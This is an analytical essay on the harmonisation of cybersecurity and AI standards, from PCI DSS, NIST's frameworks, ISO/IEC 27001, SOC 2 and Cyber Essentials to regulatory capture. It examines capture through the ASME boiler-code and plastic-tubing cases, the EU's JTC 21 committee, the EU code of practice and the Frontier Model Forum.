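In the early 2000s, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran a security programme for merchants. A shop that took all five cards could have to show several times that it was protecting card numbers. In December 2004 the companies issued a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Some of its requirements are very specific. For example, a merchant may not keep the security code printed on a card after the bank approves the payment.

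In September 2006, the five companies formed a council to maintain the standard. PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) promised common audit procedures and a single process for approving assessors, whom all five would recognise. Each company kept its own compliance programme, so they shared rules and assessors but enforced the rules separately. ATM Marketplace's *Big five credit card companies form PCI security council* (2006) called this the first time the five had agreed on a single framework, presumably because the 2004 standard had no shared body behind it.

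The card companies had several advantages over the accounting boards. They all dealt with the same merchants, who had reason to complain about duplicate audits. None of the five lost much by giving up its own rules, since shoppers don't choose a card for the security standard its merchants follow. The companies could also enforce the shared standard without a government. They set the rules for the banks that process card payments, and the banks write those rules into their contracts with merchants. A merchant that doesn't comply may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

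It also helped that the founders were writing rules mainly for other firms. Merchants paid for most of the new equipment and audits, while the card companies benefited from safer payments. The five founders own and govern the council equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *About Us*. Merchants that join can comment on drafts and elect advisers but don't own a share.

### Did the card standard reduce breaches?

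The best-known evidence comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which had a business assessing firms against the standard. Its 2010 study found that only 22% of organisations complied when Verizon first examined them (Dissent, 2010, *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study*). It also found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to comply than a normal population of card-standard clients (Dissent, 2010; Prince, 2010, *Verizon*).

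These figures allow a rough estimate of the difference in risk. If 22% of ordinary clients complied and 11% of breached ones did, the risk of a breach for a compliant firm, relative to a non-compliant one, would be

(0.11 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.89 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 0.44

A compliant firm would have been less than half as likely to suffer a breach. But firms that comply probably have more money and better technical staff, which would protect them anyway. Investigators who arrive after a breach are looking for faults, so they may also judge a firm more harshly than an assessor on a routine visit would. And Verizon sold assessments, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

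A survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found a similar pattern. Over two years, 64% of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data, compared with 38% of non-compliant ones, according to eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011). The firms reported their own breaches, and those with poor monitoring may have missed some. Organisations in the survey still doubted that the standard had made them more secure.

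The council has made a stronger claim that is harder to test. According to Vijayan (2015), it argues that a fully compliant company cannot be breached, so any breached company must have fallen out of compliance. Preliminary results from another Verizon study seemed to support this, because none of the breached companies in it had been fully compliant at the time.

That finding means little without the number of breaches. Violino (2015) reports that 80% of businesses failed their interim assessment, the check between full annual ones. If 80% of all firms are out of compliance at any moment, ten breached firms would all be non-compliant about 11% of the time by chance alone (0.8 to the power of 10). With thirty breached firms, the probability falls to about 0.1%. The finding is also weaker because an investigator can usually find one lapse among the many requirements a firm has to meet.

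The 80% failure rate may be more useful than the breach figures. It suggests that many firms prepared for the annual assessment and then let their controls slip, even though they faced a single detailed standard and penalties for ignoring it.

### NIST's framework beside ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST published it a year later. It had five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and a 2024 revision added a sixth, govern. The framework lists outcomes under each function, such as keeping an inventory of all the organisation's devices.

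NIST designed its 2014 framework to work alongside existing standards. Beside each outcome, it listed the matching parts of other documents, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's own catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. A firm that already followed ISO/IEC 27001 could use this crosswalk to see which outcomes it had covered and which it had missed. The framework also had no certificate that could threaten anyone's business.

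Buyers who want proof of a supplier's security usually ask for evidence such as a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard first published in 2005. The certificate applies to the firm's management system for information security. The firm assesses its own risks, chooses its controls and explains in writing why it has left out any of the standard's reference controls. It also decides which parts of the business the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check that the service it is buying is included.

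A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that handles other firms' data, such as a cloud provider. The accountant uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, of which those for security are compulsory and those for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing are optional. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over several months. If a cloud provider promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day, a customer could learn from a Type 2 report, but not from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, that the accountant checked 25 departures and found two accounts still open a week later.

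| | What an assessment covers | Who assesses | What the buyer or bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Outcomes that the firm selects | Nobody, unless the firm arranges it | The firm's own account |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The management system, within limits the firm sets | A certification body, with yearly visits | A three-year certificate |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the firm describes, against accountants' criteria | An independent accountant | A detailed report, usually confidential |
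| PCI DSS | Specified protections for card data | An approved assessor, or the merchant itself if it is small | A statement of compliance |

Both audits have survived because they suit different customers. American customers often ask for SOC 2, while ISO/IEC 27001 is better known elsewhere. Many of the same records can be used for both, which lowers the cost of a second audit. A software company that sells in both the US and Europe may buy both, and has little reason to push for the two to be merged.

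NIST's cybersecurity framework has become the common reference point. In 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the US president, asked industry about overlapping security rules. All four respondents from the communications sector cited the framework as a model, according to ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024). CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, said the framework has been widely adopted and has lasted because it is flexible and voluntary.

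Verizon, one of the four, was more candid about that flexibility, saying that "mere use" of the framework doesn't ensure any specific level of security because some companies use it for sophisticated programmes and others barely apply it. It suggested that agencies work together to ensure minimum levels of implementation in the sector. Widespread use of NIST's framework is therefore much stronger evidence of shared vocabulary than of shared practice.

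### How the voluntary framework became compulsory

In May 2017 President Trump signed an executive order requiring every federal agency to use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to manage its cybersecurity risk and to report on how it was doing so. NIST had not changed the text, and the framework stayed voluntary for private companies.

The order added less than it might seem, because federal law already required agencies to protect their systems under NIST's standards, including the detailed catalogue of controls, and inspectors already reviewed their work each year. The framework gave agencies a common way to organise and report what they were doing. An agency without such controls would have learned from the framework what to aim for, but not how strong its defences had to be.

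Agencies have since relied on NIST's more detailed documents when they regulate suppliers. In October 2026 the government was close to finishing rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). The rules would require these contractors to adopt strict NIST standards and report breaches within 72 hours. Like the card companies, the government can insist on this because a contractor that refuses loses the work.

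### Overlapping rules from regulators

Regulators have not reached the kind of agreement the card companies did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private firms in June 2026, issued by 37 agencies. Eighty of them required firms to send reports to the government, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). Forty-eight required reports of security incidents, 52 required plans or technical information, and 25 required the results of audits or reviews.

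The total overstates what any one firm faces. GAO found the rules by keyword search, used judgement to sort them, and included regulations in which cybersecurity is a minor clause. A credit union and a stock exchange also answer to different agencies. One firm can still face several sets of rules, and financial services alone had 15 incident-reporting regulations from eight agencies.

Suppose a listed bank chartered in New York discovers ransomware on its network. Federal banking regulators require a report within 36 hours of the bank deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. New York's financial regulator allows 72 hours, and the SEC's 2023 rule allows four business days after the company judges the incident material to investors. A further federal rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), would require a report within 72 hours of a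 reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and within 24 hours of any ransom payment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. If customers' data has leaked, state notification laws apply too. The bank's lawyers have to work out which rules the incident triggers while its engineers are still dealing with the attack.

ONCD received 86 responses to its 2023 consultation, from 11 of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, reported that many security chiefs spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. These figures cover all compliance work, including rules that would remain after any harmonisation, so they don't show how much time overlapping rules take, though they are sometimes read that way. They also come from an organisation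 whose members would like fewer rules.

Industry complaints about overlapping cybersecurity regulations have been consistent. In September 2025, GAO convened seven industry representatives from different sectors, who described mostly negative effects, including redundant work and conflicts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In 2026, representatives of three sectors told GAO of similar problems and said the rules made their jobs much more difficult (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). Participants in earlier panels also told GAO that cybersecurity regulations had helped industry in some ways.

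ONCD separates three degrees of agreement between regulators, which correspond roughly to wording, measurements and checking. Regulators align their rules when they use the same categories, for example by both requiring controls on who can log in. They harmonise the rules when they accept the same kinds of login check. They grant reciprocity when one accepts another's finding that a firm has passed, without assessing the firm again. NIST's framework helps mainly with alignment. The card companies reached all three because they shared a standard, audit procedures and assessors.

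### Harmonisation since 2025

Federal efforts to harmonise cybersecurity rules have mostly stalled. A forum where regulators discussed common approaches has been inactive since late 2024, and the Trump administration paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on harmonisation while it reviewed the document. The White House promised to streamline regulation in its March 2026 cyber strategy, but by July it had no plan for doing so. Regulators kept adding requirements. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission expanded its cybersecurity reporting rules for undersea cables.

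CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, shows how hard it is to reconcile incident reporting across government. It created a council for the task. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, drawing on the council's work, recommended shared definitions, deadlines and triggers, but by May 2026 the department had not reported on its progress. The reporting rule missed its October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review on 10 November 2026. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Matishak's *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026) reports that he was leaving the post by 20 November.

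The rule could reduce duplication if the government accepts one report in place of several, which officials have said they will explore with banks. Otherwise it will add another deadline. No single body can impose a solution, because each agency writes rules under its own laws and some are independent of the president.

Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance has made fixing these inefficiencies less important. Software can turn one incident record into several agencies' forms, but it can't reconcile conflicting duties. Like a good crosswalk, it would also leave firms with less reason to press for common rules.

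### The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

In 2014 Britain introduced Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt updates. At the basic level, a certifier verifies an organisation's self-assessment. The "Plus" level adds independent testing. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts.

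Ministers describe the results as proof that Cyber Essentials works. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said in 2024 that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), gave an earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

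Selection could explain much of the gap, since careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. In an invented example, careful firms make 1 claim a year per 100 firms and careless ones make 10. If 90% of certified firms are careful, against 30% of the rest, certified firms will make 74% fewer claims (1.9 per 100 firms against 7.3), even if certification has no effect.

The evaluation does not settle the matter. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, but did not try to measure the difference in successful attacks. The evaluators acknowledged that users may have been more security-minded to begin with. They considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have partly addressed this, but chose a comparison group because it was quicker. Most users (82%) were confident that the controls protected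 them, but organisations without the certificate were similarly confident about their own security.

There is some evidence that the controls work. A 2015 study cited by DSIT found that they dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with without them. The scheme does not claim to stop advanced, targeted attacks. For 35% of users, government contracts were the main reason for first getting certified, so caution was not the main motive for at least some of them.

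Among 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of Cyber Essentials' five sets of controls. That is only about 22 firms, reporting on themselves, but the result fits the design of ISO/IEC 27001. The standard certifies how a firm manages its risks, so a certified firm can still have unpatched computers.

### Will NIST's AI framework follow the same path?

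NIST modeled its AI framework on its cybersecurity framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 now has the role in AI that ISO/IEC 27001 has in security. The two AI standards are therefore likely to coexist in hospitals, banks and retailers, as the security standards do. Organizations would use NIST's terms, and buyers would ask for an ISO certificate when they want proof.

In 2014, however, the cybersecurity framework could direct a firm from a broad outcome to detailed controls that security teams had used for years. The documents that NIST's AI framework maps to seldom set numerical limits, so they give a firm much less to act on. An order like the one in 2017 would make agencies use the AI framework's headings, but those headings would refer to fewer detailed requirements.

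Politics may also matter more for AI than it did for cybersecurity. Obama commissioned the cybersecurity framework and Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies, which gave firms good reason to expect it to last. The AI framework was two and a half years old when the White House directed NIST to remove some topics from it. A company may hesitate to build its compliance programme around a document whose scope could change with each administration.

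A short list of checkable measures, like the one in Cyber Essentials, could usefully complement the management standards. For software that ranks emergency patients, the list might require a hospital to test error rates for each group of patients before use, repeat the tests after every update, and keep a working way to switch the software off. An assessor could check all of these without judging the hospital's whole governance system.

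The card standard is a less promising model for frontier developers. The card companies agreed on rules that merchants had to follow, whereas the signatories of the White House Accord would be restricting themselves. Developers do have similar power over their customers, and could agree on one identity check for anyone seeking a model with strong hacking or biological skills. A research laboratory would then have to pass the check only once. But the developers would have to accept each other's decisions, and some might prefer to compete by approving customers faster.

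AI has fewer rules to reconcile than cybersecurity, so its regulators have a chance to agree early on what counts as a reportable incident. Agreement is much easier before dozens of agencies have written their own definitions. Cybersecurity regulators missed that chance, because the federal council on cyber incidents began its work only after many agencies had written theirs.

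## Who gains influence, and when is it capture?

Early agreement on definitions favours whoever is present when drafting starts, which for AI frameworks has mostly been the companies that build the technology. Their influence isn't necessarily capture. Developers know a lot about how their models fail, and a committee that excluded them would probably write worse rules.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, which the industry itself intends and brings about. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

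- give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong
- show that the policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss complain that many accusations of capture establish only a motive. Scholars have long cited an 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to come to share the railways' point of view. But the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture.

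The test will miss some cases of capture, since firms seldom write down that they intend to weaken a rule. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are currently more common than missed cases.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the rules do less good than they could, but the public is still better off with them. Under strong capture, it would be better to scrap or replace them. Firms may serve their own interests by lobbying for stricter rules that small rivals can't afford, such as a compulsory audit that a large AI developer could easily pay for but a start-up couldn't. They may also seek to weaken rules and their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

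The first step is usually the hardest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using laws as the yardstick, because elected representatives passed them. This works for Europe's AI standards, since the AI Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but not for the White House Accord, which has no law behind it. A developer can't capture a frontier safety framework that it writes for itself, so the question of capture arises only when a government or standards body adopts the developer's wording for everyone.

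### Early information and a single voice

In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli report that a country's economic power doesn't decide whether its firms win inside private international bodies. Its firms do well if they learn early what the body plans to work on and present a common position once the work begins. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than two thousand firms in several countries and conducted over two hundred interviews about the IASB, ISO and the IEC. ISO and the IEC together produce about 85% of international product standards.

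Learning about a proposed standard early helps firms because a committee's first decisions settle what the standard will cover and whose text it will start from. Firms that join later can only ask for amendments. Firms also need to agree on a position at home, because each country has one member body at ISO and domestic disagreement weakens that country's position.

American interests tended to prevail in financial rules, and European interests in product rules. American companies had one accounting board, FASB, to keep them informed and combine their views, while Europe had many national accounting bodies. For product standards, each European country has one main national body, such as DIN in Germany, and these bodies work together through CEN and CENELEC. The United States has hundreds of organisations that write standards, and some compete with ISO. American generator makers, for example,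 would have brought two positions to an international meeting, UL's and PGMA's.

American firms therefore had a lot of influence over IFRS, which their own country never adopted.

Büthe and Mattli's finding concerns which firms and countries win. It doesn't establish that the public loses, since European manufacturers might beat American ones with a safer design. It does suggest that influence over AI rules may be found early in the process and among firms that have already agreed with each other.

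### Rules that few people watch

The winners Büthe and Mattli describe had to compete with rivals to shape the rules, but Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar, is more concerned with rules that almost nobody contests. He argues in *Thin Political Markets* that corporate managers face little opposition over technical rules because they have the expertise and the public hardly knows the issues exist. In *Political Standards*, he adds that the few people qualified to advise a standards board almost always have a commercial interest in its decisions.

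The main example is an American accounting rule for takeovers. If a company pays $1 billion for a business whose identifiable assets, less its debts, are worth $600 million, the other $400 million is goodwill, which covers things like reputation and customer loyalty. In the 1990s many American buyers could use a method called pooling, in which they added the two companies' books together and recorded no goodwill.

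In 1999 FASB proposed to abolish pooling, partly because the SEC worried about its misuse. Buyers would have had to record the $400 million and write it off over no more than 20 years, which would have cut reported profits by at least $20 million a year. The final rules of 2001 abolished pooling but dropped the yearly write-off. Under one of them, SFAS 142, a company reduced its goodwill only when it estimated that the value had fallen.

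In *The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting*, Ramanna (2008) found evidence consistent with FASB having issued SFAS 142 in response to political pressure. Firms that would have more discretion under the rule showed more support for it in their lobbying. In a thesis version of the paper, Ramanna also linked firms that favoured pooling, through political contributions, to members of Congress who were pressing FASB on the subject.

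FASB's goodwill rule is better evidence of capture than a list of committee members, because FASB changed its proposal and the firms that pushed for the change gained from it. The firms' political contributions show a connection, but FASB might have changed its mind without them. Investors didn't clearly lose either, since writing off goodwill over a fixed 20 years is also arbitrary. FASB still abolished pooling, so this looks like weak capture at most.

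AI gets far more public attention than goodwill accounting ever did, but most of it goes to the technology's general dangers. Very few people outside the companies could say whether a particular capability threshold is too high.

### Two cases that reached the Supreme Court

The clearest American evidence of manipulated standards comes from lawsuits, because courts can force companies to hand over documents and make witnesses testify.

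The first case concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler code that most states had adopted as law. In 1971 a small manufacturer, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. The subcommittee's chair worked for a boiler insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler.

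The two men helped to plan a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay, such as Hydrolevel's. The chair then drafted ASME's answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe. The code itself did not change, but McDonnell & Miller used the answer to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because the men had appeared to act with its authority.

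The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many American governments adopt. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal, already approved by an expert panel, to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in more buildings. Steel tubing makers recruited 230 people, including sales agents and an executive's wife, to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules, but in Allied Tube (1988) the Supreme Court refused to protect their campaign as political lobbying.

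Both cases meet the second and third parts of Carpenter and Moss's test better than almost any academic study of capture. The margin was four votes, so the 230 recruits almost certainly decided the result. The cases are weaker on the public interest, because the courts were protecting fair competition and didn't have to decide which tubing was safer in a fire.

The victims were also companies that could prove lost sales and pay for lawyers. A patient harmed by hospital software that met a lenient AI standard would find it much harder to show that anyone had rigged the standard. Antitrust law is therefore more useful against a firm that uses a standard against a competitor than against an industry whose members all want an easier standard.

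### The European committee for AI standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting the standards. Following them will be the easiest way to comply with the AI Act.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own, mostly from LinkedIn. Its report *Bias baked in* identified 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

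The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reported more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who was missing. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who reported their membership online. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work, so the method may overstate their share.

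The European Commission later gave a conflicting figure. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants, and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. But in February 2026 it cited a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not say how many people responded. Some of the independents may be self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted on the industry side, so the two counts may conflict less than they seem to.

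Neither count measures influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. National standards bodies hold the votes, and company employees sit on their committees too. More than half of the French AI committee came from industry and 4% from civil society. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

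A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert described people from seven countries making the same point at a meeting, and added that "they all have the same line manager". If this is accurate, a multinational can speak with a single voice across countries, an advantage that Büthe and Mattli found in well-organised national industries. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders must present the position their national committee has agreed.

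Other groups have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU funds both organisations, but neither has a vote on the final text.

### Did companies change the European standards?

The best-documented dispute over content concerned ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who sat on both the European committee, JTC 21, and the international one, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

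ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the AI Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hospital's patient-ranking software regularly places a small minority of patients too low. This might be a minor risk to the hospital if few of those patients ever complain, but it would be a serious risk to the patients.

JTC 21 decided to review the standard line by line and keep only what fitted. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the AI Act. The companies therefore largely failed to move the content in their direction.

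The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Deliberately holding up a standard so that a law takes effect later, or with less force, would be corrosive capture. The interviewees' suspicions are evidence of motive, but Corporate Europe Observatory produced no documents showing intent.

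It also found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Of seven international standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. These findings show who wrote the starting text, but showing capture would still require comparing particular clauses with the AI Act, as the Commission did with ISO/IEC 42001.

### Criticism of the process and the Ombudsman's inquiry

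Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, have both worked on AI standards and have criticised the European standard-setting process. They accept that private committees do well at making products work together and at setting minimum levels of physical safety. But how much unfairness a hiring system may show is not a technical question like whether a plug fits its socket. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their proposal that private bodies keep the technical questions and the Commission preside over questions like fairness in a more open process.

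The warning that well-resourced firms can shape standards to suit themselves is based on their opportunity to do so. The Commission would also face lobbying if it took over the drafting, but people who disagreed with its choices would at least know whom to hold responsible.

The Commission replies that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies will be the standards' main users. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also points to its own supervision, with seven officials following JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the requirements' level of detail.

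Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case (1974/2025/MIK) on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open, and made other suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

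The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21. A serious official review makes strong capture less likely, because people who don't work for the industry can reject a weak draft.

The lack of public records remains a problem. JTC 21's agendas and minutes are not public, participants may not reveal each other's affiliations when they repeat what they heard, and consultants don't have to name their clients. Even the Commission says the list it can see gives only the national body that appointed each expert. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the EU's top court had required public access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on the documents behind them. Outsiders will be able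 to read the final text, but they won't know who proposed each clause, and they would need that information to apply the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

### The code of practice and the Frontier Model Forum

More of the drafting of the EU's code of practice took place in public. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Academics and other independent experts chaired the working groups. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, AI model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other groups did not attend.

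The Commission published drafts, so readers can see what changed. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code of July 2025 names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, although signatories must still consider whether their models create other systemic risks.

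That changes the content and reduces the work required of developers. Companies had an interest in a shorter list, but the drafters also had to follow the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software can discriminate. We can't tell from the drafts alone which consideration decided the matter.

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that the code imposed a real burden. Other large developers signed, perhaps because they already did most of what it required.

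Frontier developers also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes papers on testing and safeguards, and its members share information about threats. Members gain both of the advantages that Büthe and Mattli identified, because they learn about new risks first and can agree on a position before a government asks for one. The Forum could also help them settle on a common test, which convergence requires. Its existence is evidence of access, but to show capture, critics would need to find a rule that changed because of it.

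| Case | What firms did | What changed | Evidence that firms caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill accounting | Lobbied FASB, and supported members of Congress who pressed it | FASB dropped the yearly write-off | Suggestive, from statistics |
| Boiler code | Helped to plan the question and wrote the answer | The code's interpretation | Strong, from court records |
| Electrical code | Recruited 230 voters | The proposal failed by four votes | Strong, from court records |
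| JTC 21 | Took a large part and promoted ISO/IEC 42001 | The work took longer, but the standard was not adopted whole | Interviews only |
| EU code of practice | Attended separate workshops | Discrimination left the list of named risks | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Coordinated with each other | No known rule | None |

### Insurers and large buyers

Insurers and large customers can influence a framework without joining its committee by refusing to deal with firms that don't follow it. The fire insurers who backed UL and the card companies that set rules for merchants had reason to want the rules to work because they would share the losses if the rules failed.

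An insurer shares the public's interest in preventing harm only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose two safety measures each halve the chance of a different harm. The first harm would cost $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The second would cost $10 billion and has a 0.01% chance. The insurer's policy pays out at most $50 million.

| | Yearly saving to the insurer | Yearly saving to everyone |
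|---|---|---|
| Measure against the $1 million harm | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Measure against the $10 billion harm | $2,500 | $500,000 |

The insurer would offer a discount up to ten times as large for the first measure, even though the second is worth twenty times as much to society. Insurers may therefore improve the frameworks used by hospitals, banks and retailers, whose losses are mostly modest and frequent, but do little about the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

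Insurers can decline to cover AI risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that remove generative AI harm from general liability cover. An insurer that uses one has much less reason to care which framework its client follows. Some newer firms do the opposite. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published its own standard for AI agents in 2025 and links it to insurance. If enough customers buy that cover, a private insurer's list of controls could compete with ISO/IEC 42001.

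An insurer's presence on a committee doesn't guarantee independence, because insurers may have commercial ties too. The chair who drafted the damaging letter about Hydrolevel worked for an insurer.

A large buyer's influence depends on what it wants from the framework. A hospital group that would be held responsible if software ranked its patients wrongly has a reason to ask its suppliers for error rates. A buyer that mainly needs paperwork may be satisfied with a certificate, and suppliers will provide whatever it accepts. Some of the largest buyers of AI services also sell them, so these buyers may ask suppliers to follow a standard they themselves helped write.

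### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards are the best available way to govern AI. They accept that industry can capture standards, because large firms employ full-time standards specialists, know more than other participants, and can shape a requirement to raise a smaller rival's costs. But they fault critics for comparing private committees with an ideal regulator instead of real ones.

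Their case rests partly on expertise. Companies see their systems fail in use, and they can pay for specialists whom governments can't afford. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs. Firms that help write a standard are also more likely to follow it in earnest. These are good reasons to have companies on a committee, but they don't justify letting companies outvote everyone else on how much discrimination is acceptable. Mueller and Yoo themselves say that such choices involve values, and that leaving them to a narrow group would not be politically sustainable.

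They also think differences between firms limit any one group's power. Chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and the firms that build products on those models want different things. These differences should help against a company that tries to handicap its competitors, although the plastic tubing maker had to go to court after losing the vote. They offer less protection when the firms agree, for instance that a test should be cheap or a threshold high.

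Even under open procedures, the usual rules let a committee reach "consensus" over the objections of a small group. If civil society supplied 15% of participants and most of them objected, the remaining 85% could still approve the text after making a genuine effort to resolve the disagreement. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants. Campaigners could then block weak standards and companies could block strict ones, so the rule might produce fewer standards or slower ones. They also recommend support for groups that can't afford to take part, and rules on conflicts of interest. Their main precedent is ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, which has kept working despite complaints that a few companies have too much influence.

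Outside pressure should also help. Governments can threaten to regulate, and the generator makers tightened their standard when a federal rule looked likely. Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful firm would do. The public may turn against companies that choose a lenient standard, but only if people notice, and Ramanna's work suggests that they often don't.

Mueller and Yoo point out that firms capture regulators too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. That figure has the same weakness as the count of JTC 21's members, because it counts contacts and doesn't show that the agency's rules got worse. Regulators also usually leave more evidence of how they reached their decisions. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, respond to significant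 comments and defend its reasons in court if someone sues. That is how the public learned why CPSC found the generator standard inadequate.

Mueller and Yoo's defence therefore depends on private committees being open, which they say includes open information as well as open membership. JTC 21 takes comments from anyone on its finished drafts but keeps its minutes and its members' affiliations private.

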